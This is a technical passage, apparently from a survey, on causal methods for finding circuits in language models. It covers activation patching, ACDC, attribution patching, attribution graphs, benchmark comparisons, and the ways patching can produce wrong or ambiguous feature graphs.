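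The evidence on which replacement works best is mixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, found better circuits with values from a contrasting prompt than with means or with values fitted to harm the model's performance as little as possible. But it also used contrasting prompts to score the circuits, which favours that choice. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their patching method on two small transformers compiled from known programs. It recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with values from other inputs.

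### Breaking and restoring a behaviour

Resampling uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Values can be patched in either direction. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* puts a clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose A and B are both active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one, and both affect C.

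| How C depends on A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | C stops firing | No effect |
| Either one is enough | No effect | C fires |

Both features have an edge to C in both rows, but each method misses the edges in one row. A researcher who tests one feature at a time therefore needs both methods. Backup heads take over when another head fails, which resembles the case in the second row, so noising can miss the heads they back up.

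Denoising can also hide earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt is random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already reflects everything before it. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore "Prize", because the neuron still has no information about "Peace". Noising finds both the head and the neuron.

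### Which directions an experiment reveals

Causal discovery has its own theory of what experiments add to observation. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) represents an experiment by its targets, the variables whose values the researcher sets. Setting a target removes every arrow into it, as with the do-operator.

Two graphs are *interventionally Markov equivalent* if no data from a given set of experiments can distinguish them. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that this happens exactly when the graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures and, for each experiment, their skeletons still match after we delete the arrows into its targets. Their theorem assumes that, for each variable, at least one experiment does not intervene on it. Recordings made without any intervention satisfy this assumption for all variables.

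An experiment therefore determines the direction of every edge with exactly one end among its targets. Suppose A and B are adjacent and the researcher sets only B. This removes the edge if it is A → B but leaves it in place if it is B → A, so the two graphs have different skeletons and the data can distinguish them. If the researcher sets both A and B, the edge disappears in either case, and the researcher learns nothing about it.

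Meek's rules can then use these results to direct other edges. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2008) gives an example with five variables and six edges: V – W, V – X, W – X, W – Y, X – Y and Y – Z. Observation directs none of the edges and leaves 12 possible graphs. Suppose a researcher randomises X and finds that V, W and Y all still depend on it. This gives X → V, X → W and X → Y. Since X and Z are not adjacent, Meek's first rule then gives Y → Z. Only V – W and W – Y remain undirected, which leaves three possible graphs. A second experiment, on W, directs both edges.

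How much an experiment settles depends on which variable it targets. In a chain of five variables without colliders, observation leaves five possible graphs, one for each variable where the chain could start. Experimenting on the middle variable leaves at most two. Experimenting on a variable at one end leaves four, or one if the chain starts there.

A *hard* intervention sets a variable regardless of its usual causes, while a *soft* intervention changes how the variable depends on those causes without removing the dependence. Setting an SAE feature to zero is hard, and doubling it is soft because the doubled value still depends on earlier features. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) proves that the two kinds narrow down the graph equally well if the researcher also has data without interventions.

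Their proof adds each experiment to the graph as an extra node E with an arrow into its target. Suppose a soft experiment targets A. If the true edge is B → A, the enlarged graph contains the v-structure E → A ← B. If the true edge is A → B, it contains the chain E → A → B, and B changes when the researcher runs the experiment. The Verma–Pearl theorem on skeletons and v-structures then applies to the enlarged graph.

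Soft interventions can be less informative than hard ones when there is no undisturbed data. Suppose a researcher has one dataset from an experiment on A and another from an experiment on B. Hard interventions reveal the direction, because A and B are dependent in only one dataset. With soft interventions, A and B may be dependent in both, and Yang and colleagues show that either direction can then explain the data. This is rarely a problem in a neural network, because researchers can always run the model without a patch.

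When each feature comes from a different layer, the order of computation already gives the direction of every edge between them. The theory is more useful for variables that have no such order, as long as they do not affect each other in a cycle.

### How many experiments are enough?

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) gives the number of experiments needed to identify any causal graph over N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough when N > 2. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, ⌊log₂(N)⌋ + 1 are enough. For 64 features, that is 63 single-variable experiments or 7 multi-variable ones. Some graphs require the full number in each case.

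Six experiments are enough for 64 features. Each feature gets a number from 0 to 63, written with six binary digits. The first experiment randomises the 32 features whose first digit is 1, the second randomises the 32 whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of features, some experiment randomises exactly one of them.

Such an experiment shows whether the randomised feature affects the other. If it doesn't, the arrow could still point the other way, or there could be no edge. An experiment that randomises neither feature distinguishes these cases by showing whether the two are adjacent. Feature 63, whose binary digits are all 1, is randomised in all six experiments, so a seventh experiment with no intervention is needed.

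Limiting how many features each experiment can randomise raises the number of experiments needed. If the limit is eight of the 64 features, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 19.

Their bounds hold under several conditions:

- The data include every common cause of the variables.
- There are no cycles and no selection bias.
- The graph accounts for every independence in each experiment, and the researcher knows these independences exactly.
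- Nothing is known in advance about the graph.

An "experiment" here is a dataset large enough to test independence, not a single run. The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is adjacent. Eberhardt conjectured that if the researcher already knows the observational equivalence class, the number of experiments needed depends only on the size of the largest group of variables that are all adjacent to one another. In the five-variable example, that group has three members, so the conjecture gives two experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues also conjectured that N single-target experiments or 2 log₂(N) experiments with many targets are enough for N variables with hidden common causes. For 64 features, that is 64 or 12 experiments.

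Features in a neural network violate the last condition, because layer order rules out half of the possible arrows, and they usually violate the first as well. The figures of 63 and 7 therefore don't estimate how much patching a feature graph requires.

Because a model's run can be repeated exactly, a researcher can compare patched runs with a clean run on the same prompt. Suppose 64 features come from 64 different layers. The researcher patches the first feature. At each later feature, they record the value the model computes, then reset the feature to its value from the clean run before continuing. One patched run thus measures the first feature's direct effect on all the others. The last feature has none after it, so 63 patched runs and one clean run measure every direct effect on that prompt, even if the features have hidden common causes. But an edge that has no effect on this prompt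 may have one on another, so the researcher would have to repeat the process on many prompts.

### Automated patching with ACDC

Testing every edge by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023. Their algorithm, *Automatic Circuit DisCovery* (ACDC), is the best-known search of this kind. It starts with all the connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs, and works backwards from the output. For each connection, it replaces the signal that one component sends to another with the signal from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the connection permanently if

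KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ.

G is the full model, H is the circuit so far, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's. A larger threshold τ deletes more connections.

Like the PC algorithm from causal discovery, ACDC starts with every possible edge and deletes those that fail a test. PC's significance level plays a similar role to ACDC's τ. But PC tests whether two variables are independent, while ACDC tests whether a connection matters to the output, so ACDC also deletes real connections that are irrelevant to the task. ACDC does not need to determine the directions of edges, because the model's architecture provides them.

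PC provably finds the right equivalence class if its assumptions hold, whereas *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes most circuit-finding methods as heuristics without rigorous guarantees. Whether ACDC deletes a connection depends on which ones it has already deleted, and the order of testing affected the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

The best-known result from 2023 is for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had identified. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, ACDC missed the heads that lower the correct name's score unless its threshold was very small. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the circuits they used for comparison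 were found by people and may contain mistakes.

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether actual patching beats faster approximations. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on copying a word from earlier in a sequence. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the gradient method EAP-ig recovered 2% to 15%. Makou and colleagues note that EAP-ig ranks connections separately, so the ones it keeps may not join up into a working circuit.

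*MIB* found no consistent advantage for patching. It tested *exact edge patching*, which patches each connection in turn but, unlike ACDC, always starts from the full model. The first column of results below shows how well each method ranked the connections of a network with a known circuit, where 1 is perfect. The other columns show how much the behaviour of circuits of various sizes differed from the full model's, where 0 is best.

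| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP-ig (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests two reasons. It ran exact patching on fewer examples because the method is slow, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. ACDC partly avoids the second problem by testing each connection after deleting others, which may explain why it did so much better in Makou and colleagues' study. *MIB* did not include ACDC, so this explanation is a guess.

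Information flow routes is the only observational method in the table. It draws a connection when one component's output closely resembles another's input, without changing either. On the known circuit it did nearly as well as EAP-ig, but on the language models' own circuits its performance was much closer to random.

Combining methods has since improved some of these scores. In Arad, Belinkov and colleagues' *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a method that learns which connections to delete. On GPT-2 small's name task, the combined method scored 2.43 on a measure of circuit performance, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and its circuits were among the closest to the full model's behaviour.

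Patching still requires a lot of compute. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC takes about five hours to find a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient methods take less than ten seconds. Patching a connection takes two forward passes, so testing every connection between two neighbouring layers with 16,384 features each would take more than 500 million passes.

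## Can weights and gradients replace patching?

Researchers can avoid much of the computation that patching requires because they have the network's exact equations, which scientists in most fields lack for their systems. They can differentiate these equations to find how much feature B would respond to a small change in feature A, without changing A.

The derivative describes the effect of an intervention, as the change in B per unit change in A when the patch becomes very small. The earlier pair of networks have identical recordings, but the derivative is 1 in the network that computes B = A and 0 in the one that computes B = W. As with patching, hidden common causes do not distort the result.

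### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let M be a number computed from the model's output, such as the score for "Beijing" minus the score for "Abuja". Let a be an activation on the original prompt and a + δ its value on the other prompt. If M is smooth, the effect of the patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where ∇M is the gradient at a, and H contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, keeps only the first term. If a China feature drops from 6 to 0 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is −0.6.

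The method saves compute by using a *backward pass*, which works back from M to find its gradient with respect to every activation at once. For each prompt, two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching every feature.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient of M with respect to the receiver's input. For two features, the estimate is

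(change in A) × (direct slope of B with respect to A) × (slope of M with respect to B).

In the earlier linear example, A fell from 4 to 0, B rose by 0.5 per unit of A, and C rose by 0.8 per unit of B. If C is the output, the edge from A to B has a weight of −4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −1.6. This estimate exactly matches the patching result because the example is linear.

### Thresholds and saturation

A gradient describes the function only at its starting point, so it can miss what happens during a large change.

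| M | Change in A | Actual effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(A, 2) | 6 to 0 | −2 | 0 |
| max(0, A − 0.5) | 0 to 5 | +4.5 | 0 |
| max(0, A − 0.5) | 5 to 0 | −4.5 | −5 |

In the first row, M has *saturated* and no longer responds to small changes in A, so the gradient is zero even though removing A has a large effect. In the second row, A starts below a threshold, and the estimate again misses the edge. A gradient of zero is therefore not evidence that an edge is absent.

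*Integrated gradients* addresses this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. For the first row, five evenly spaced points are 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6. The slope is 0 at three of them and 1 at two, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −2.4. With more points, the estimate approaches the true value of −2.

*MIB* tests two versions of this method for edges. EAP-ig-activations moves the activations in one layer at a time from one value to the other, while EAP-ig-inputs moves the whole prompt's input vectors. The input version takes less compute because the amount doesn't grow with the number of layers, but it estimates something different. Suppose M = A × B, where A and B come from different layers and neither affects the other. Both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Patching A alone changes M by −1, and the activation version gives the same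 estimate. In the input version, B falls along with A, so the average slope is 0.5 and the estimate is −0.5, an error that more steps would not correct.

### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with actual patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, and 42% to 69% when it had to recall a fact.

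The table shows four of the combinations. The second-order correction adds the term ½ δᵀHδ, which requires one more backward pass. For example, if M = A² and A goes from 1 to 3, the gradient estimate is 4 and the correction adds 4, which gives the true effect of 8.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
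| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 20% | 8% | Too slow to run |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |

On Pythia, the change in activations was so large that the correction overshot. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%. On Gemma's facts, the five-step correction and integrated gradients both left an error of about 41%. Both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so their similar errors suggest that curvature is not the only source of error.

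Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the component under study. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between a neuron's own curvature and the curvature that affects the estimate, so a researcher can't tell from a feature's activation function whether its gradient is reliable.

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when actual patching ranked it 7th. Errors of this size can change which components appear in a circuit.

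A common compromise is to screen all components with gradients and patch only a shortlist, but this can miss components whose effects the gradient underestimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a small sample and uses the errors found there to adjust the remaining estimates. It leaves tests on sparse features to future work, although patching them takes the most compute.

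### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to build graphs of SAE features. In one example, they compared "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measured how strongly the model preferred "have" to "has". Their method has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and record every feature, along with each SAE's error.
2. Run a backward pass from the measure of preference.
3. Estimate each feature's effect and keep those above a threshold.
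4. Estimate the edges between the remaining features and discard the weak ones.

They used integrated gradients to improve the estimates. In phrases such as "The girls that the teacher sees", some early features detected whether a noun was plural and others detected where a phrase began or ended, while later features promoted singular or plural verbs.

These graphs leave out much of the computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.21 for its interpreted circuits, on a scale where 0 is no better than ablating everything and 1 matches the full model. An edge may be missing from such a graph only because its estimated effect on this particular output fell below the threshold.

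### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing* the method behind the "Dallas" and "Texas" graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wanted edges that show how one feature affects another, rather than how the pair affects the output. This is difficult because MLPs are strongly nonlinear.

They therefore trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that predicts MLP outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The *replacement model* is the original model with these predictions substituted for the real MLP outputs. On an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts.

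To study a single prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. It copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and its normalization denominators, and keeps both fixed. *Error nodes* add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The local replacement model therefore exactly reproduces the original activations and output on that prompt.

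Every direct route between two features is now linear, so an edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

(activation of s) × (sum of the weights along all direct routes from s to t).

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold is applied. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3.0 from "Dallas", 0.5 from "state" and 0.8 from an error node, for a total of 4.3. Without "Dallas", the total would be 1.3. If the threshold is 1.5, "Texas" would stop firing, so its activation would fall from 4.3 to 0, even though the edge from "Dallas" is only 3.0.

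An error node sends edges to later features but receives none. If "Dallas" influenced "Texas" through a computation that the transcoder did not capture, the graph would show that influence as coming from the error node. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the prompt were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal's source.

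Freezing attention hides other causes, because the graph has no edge from one feature to another if the first affects the second only by redirecting attention. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows information passing from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that the model attended to that "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".

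The transcoder may also use different mechanisms from the model, because it learns from recorded activations. Like a probe, it could read a neuron that merely duplicates the one the MLP uses. It would then predict the MLP's output perfectly, but respond to interventions on the duplicate instead of the neuron the MLP uses. Exact gradients of a replacement model can therefore have the same ambiguity as observational data.

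### Do the edges match interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how later features changed. They compared these changes with each feature's total *influence* in the graph. To compute influence, they took the absolute value of every edge and scaled the edges into each feature to add up to 1. They then multiplied the edges along each path and added up the products. If "Dallas" provides 0.6 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" provides 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" also provides 0.1 directly, the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

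The rank correlation between influence and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order, so the graphs were good at predicting which effects would be large. This test does not check the sign or exact size of an effect, because both quantities ignore signs and the correlation compares only ranks. The interventions also kept attention frozen, so they could not reveal effects that the graphs miss because they freeze attention too. As in the "Dallas" experiment, the method almost guarantees agreement on direct edges, so effects that pass through other features are more informative.

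A second test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared their activations. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). Agreement became much worse over several layers as errors accumulated. A graph can therefore be more reliable between neighbouring layers than across many.

Experiments on the model's answers gave some support. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, when the same logic would predict 92. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples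 of their original values instead of zero, so these experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### Graphs from weights alone

Laptev and colleagues (2025) built feature graphs by comparing the decoder vectors of SAE features in different layers. A feature's decoder vector is the direction in which it adds to the SAE's reconstruction. The comparison requires no prompts, and similar vectors can help trace a concept from layer to layer.

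Similarity between decoder vectors is symmetric and does not show that the later feature responds to the earlier one. Suppose an earlier feature A and a later feature B both have the decoder vector (1, 0), but B's encoder, which determines when B fires, reads only the second coordinate. Their cosine similarity is 1, but A has no direct effect on B. Both features might fire because of the same word in the prompt.

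A better measure multiplies the earlier feature's decoder vector by the later feature's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues call this product a *virtual weight* in their transcoder. Virtual weights can still mislead, because millions of features share the same residual stream and their vectors overlap by chance. A significant proportion of the very largest positive virtual weights connected features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. Such a weight would matter if a researcher forced the earlier feature on, but it probably has no effect on ordinary text.

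To remove these connections, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together:

V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features and E is the average over tokens. This made the graph easier to interpret but brought correlation back in. A weight of 0.01 multiplied by 50 gives 0.5, while a weight of 0.5 multiplied by 0.2 gives only 0.1. The adjustment also misses inhibition, since a feature that always prevents another from firing never fires alongside it.

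Weights were more informative on a narrow task. When Ameisen and colleagues included only features active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed into features for numbers ending in 5.

### Rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* scores a circuit by how much of the full model's preference for the right answer it preserves. A score of 1 matches the full model, as it does for sparse feature circuits. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of different sizes and reports two summaries. *Circuit-model distance* is the average gap from 1, so 0 is best. The *circuit performance ratio* is the average score, and higher is better.

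Arad and colleagues published results on private test data in November 2025. In the table, the first column of scores is again for the network with a known circuit, and a perfect score is 1. The other columns show circuit-model distance.

| Method | Known circuit | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
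| EAP | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-ig-inputs | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-ig-activations | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

All three methods were far better than random, but integrated gradients did not always improve on a single gradient. EAP-ig-activations ranked first on the known circuit but last on the science questions. EAP-ig-inputs had the best circuit performance ratio of the three, or tied for best, in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. Yet it was the worst at ranking the known circuit's edges, so a good performance ratio does not guarantee that a circuit contains the right edges.

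A high performance ratio can also mean that a circuit differs from the model. EAP-ig-inputs scored 3.20 on Gemma 2 2B's name task, so its circuits favored the right name far more strongly than the full model did. The circuits may lack components that lower the right name's score, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

No single recent method has proved best. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-ig-inputs. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) accounts for interactions between components, and its circuits scored better overall than circuits chosen by exactly patching one component at a time. Estimating each component's individual effect more accurately may therefore not be enough to find the best circuit. Circuit size also matters. In Makou and colleagues' tests, EAP-ig needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as the patching search ACDC to reach similar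 performance.

### Small changes and large ones

A gradient supports a claim about a small change to one feature on one prompt, such as "slightly increasing the China feature would raise the score for Beijing". Whether the claim holds for larger changes depends on the network. For the SAE features that Guo and colleagues tested, the gradient nearly always had the right sign when they steered by one maximum activation, but it broke down for most features at five times that amount.

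Turning a feature off or swapping its value is a large change. Integrated gradients can support claims about such changes if they vary only that feature and use enough steps, but a single patch gives the exact effect, often with less compute. An attribution graph also describes large changes, but in a replacement model with frozen attention and fixed errors, so claims about the original model still need to be tested by intervening on that model. Weights alone support only the weaker claim that one feature could directly affect another if both were active in a suitable context.

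## When does patching give a wrong graph or more than one?

Patching measures the effect of one change on one prompt, which is less than a graph implies. A missing arrow means that one feature doesn't affect another at all, and readers usually take an arrow to mean that the model uses the connection when nobody intervenes. Even exact measurements can therefore lead to a graph that omits real causes or shows routes the model never uses. Several incompatible graphs can also fit the same measurements.

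### Redundant causes

Suppose feature B fires if either A₁ or A₂ does, and both are active on a prompt.

| Change | A₁ | A₂ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two active features are each enough to activate B, patching either one alone leaves B unchanged, so a researcher who tests one feature at a time would draw no arrows into B. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) calls this *overdetermination* and compares it to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had missed, the bottle would still have broken.

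The search algorithm ACDC would find only one of the two causes. If it tests A₁ first, it detects no effect and permanently deletes A₁'s arrow. A₂ is then the only cause left, so its arrow stays. If the algorithm tests A₂ first, it keeps A₁ instead. Both circuits reproduce B's behaviour, but each omits a real cause.

The problem also occurs when the gate is only approximately an OR. Suppose B = tanh(A₁ + A₂), which levels off near 1, and A₁ and A₂ both equal 2. Removing either one lowers B by less than 4%, from 0.999 to 0.964, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who ignores effects below 5% would miss both arrows.

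Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from *preemption*, in which one cause keeps another inactive, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Mueller writes that ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup, though it would miss the first cause too if the backup fully compensated for its removal.

It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so removing one causes a measurable loss. But Mueller rejects the argument that a faster search justifies missing a few causes. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

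Patching A₁ and A₂ together solves the problem, but the researcher must first know which features to combine. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. In the OR example, a greedy search based on ablation has no basis for choosing its first component, because ablating either feature alone has no effect. Mueller also recommends activating features on prompts where they are inactive. Like denoising, this reveals the arrows in an OR gate without a joint patch.

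### Chains with no overall effect

A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The effects cancel in this case because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. But the same thing can happen in a simple chain. Let B = A + D, and let C fire if B is at least 1. Suppose that on some prompt A is 1 and D is 2, so B is 3 and C fires. Setting A to 0 lowers B to 2, and setting B to 0 stops C from firing. Yet setting A to 0 has no effect on C, because B stays above the threshold.

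A path from A to C therefore doesn't show that A affects C. Under conditions Mueller cites from Joseph Halpern, A is guaranteed to affect C if B lies on every path from A to C and A can produce every value that B can take. In the example, A would have to be −2 to bring B down to 0. Mueller expects neurons and SAE features to meet these conditions rarely, because many of them feed into each later neuron or feature.

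Conversely, a method that keeps only features with an effect on the output can miss how the model builds an intermediate feature. In Pythia 70M, a very small language model, Marks and colleagues had found a circuit that continues numbered lists. One of its features, in layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence, but their graph showed no arrows into it. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new graph showed features for particular numbers feeding into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. It also included less useful features, such as one for numbers inside citations.

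### An illusion from patching a direction

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that patching a direction can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 1 on prompts about China and −1 on others, but later layers don't use it. Later layers would raise the score for "Beijing" if h₂ were positive, but h₂ is 0 on every real prompt.

A researcher now patches the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a China prompt into another prompt. The activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patch changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the score for "Beijing" rises. The diagonal seems to carry information about China to the answer, although these neurons never do so on a real prompt. Patching both neurons completely would have revealed the mistake, because it changes (−1, 0) to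 (1, 0), which doesn't affect the score.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such a patch isn't necessarily misleading. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine feature can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. For example, suppose h₁ and h₂ are both 1 on China prompts and −1 on others, and later layers read only h₂. The diagonal again combines an ignored neuron with a used one, but now the used neuron carries information about China. The researcher therefore has to check what each part does on real prompts. Wu and colleagues also disputed how common the illusion is in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

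### Activations outside their normal range

The illusion depends on the activation (0, 1), which no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural distribution. They call this harmless if, for instance, later layers ignore the directions that change, and *pernicious* if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways that may not show up in the test.

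A patch can produce an effect that never occurs on real prompts, even if it sets the patched feature to a normal value. Suppose features A and A′ always have the same value on real prompts, and B = max(0, A′ − A). B is then 0 on every real prompt. If a researcher changes A from 1 to 0 and leaves A′ at 1, B becomes 1. By the definition of Geiger and colleagues, the arrow from A to B is real, because changing A can change B with everything else fixed. But the arrow doesn't help explain how the model processes real prompts. The graph is therefore wrong if it is meant to show what the network does on those prompts, but not if it is meant to show what the network could do.

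Researchers can check whether a patched activation is unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures its distance from normal activations by

D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation, μ is the average and Σ contains the variances and covariances. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The combination (1, −1) is only one standard deviation from the mean on each feature, but D is about 14 because the features almost never disagree.

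The library flags activations with D above 2 by default. That threshold suits data with a few dimensions, but in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's main activation vector, an ordinary draw from a normal distribution has a D of about 28. The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two prompts. Spurious and real effects can both be large, so this rule doesn't separate them.

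Other methods are designed to keep activations in range. *Causal scrubbing* uses values from other real inputs, and *optimal ablation* uses values that distort the computation as little as possible. Another method trains a model of normal activations and moves edited ones back towards them. Grant and colleagues proposed a training penalty that reduces divergence, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that the penalty doesn't target the pernicious part. That paper modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts, so it can score detection methods against patches known to be pernicious.

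### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a failure that can occur even if the patched activation is normal. They studied *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis about a variable the model computes. DAS learns new coordinates for an activation vector such that swapping one coordinate between prompts changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. For a linear change of coordinates, the patched activation is

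h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w.

The patch reads the difference between the two prompts along r and writes it along w. In ordinary DAS, the new coordinates come from a rotation, so r and w are the same direction. With a more flexible linear map they can differ, so a patch can read one feature and write another.

Suppose a model represents a subject's gender as −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and its number as −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Suppose also that the patch reads the feature along r = (1, 0), which measures only gender, but writes the change along w = (1, 1), which alters number too. Patching from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 × (1, 1) and gives (1, 1). The model then assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", so the patch seems to show that gender determines the verb's number. A check for unusual activations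 would miss the error, because (1, 1) is the normal activation for "the women".

Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear map can always produce one if some direction separates the prompts into two groups and another direction controls the output. The gap between the groups must be large enough, relative to the spread within each, that the patch can change the output when the groups differ without changing it when they match. A rotation can also produce parasite features, but the conditions are stricter because a rotation cannot amplify differences.

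They found the false link between gender and verb number in Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment. For example, they trained the patch to make the model more likely to call "The concert was impressive and rewarding" negative when copying from an equally positive sentence about a breakfast. On words not used in training, such patches multiplied the probability of the intended label relative to the other label by 37.

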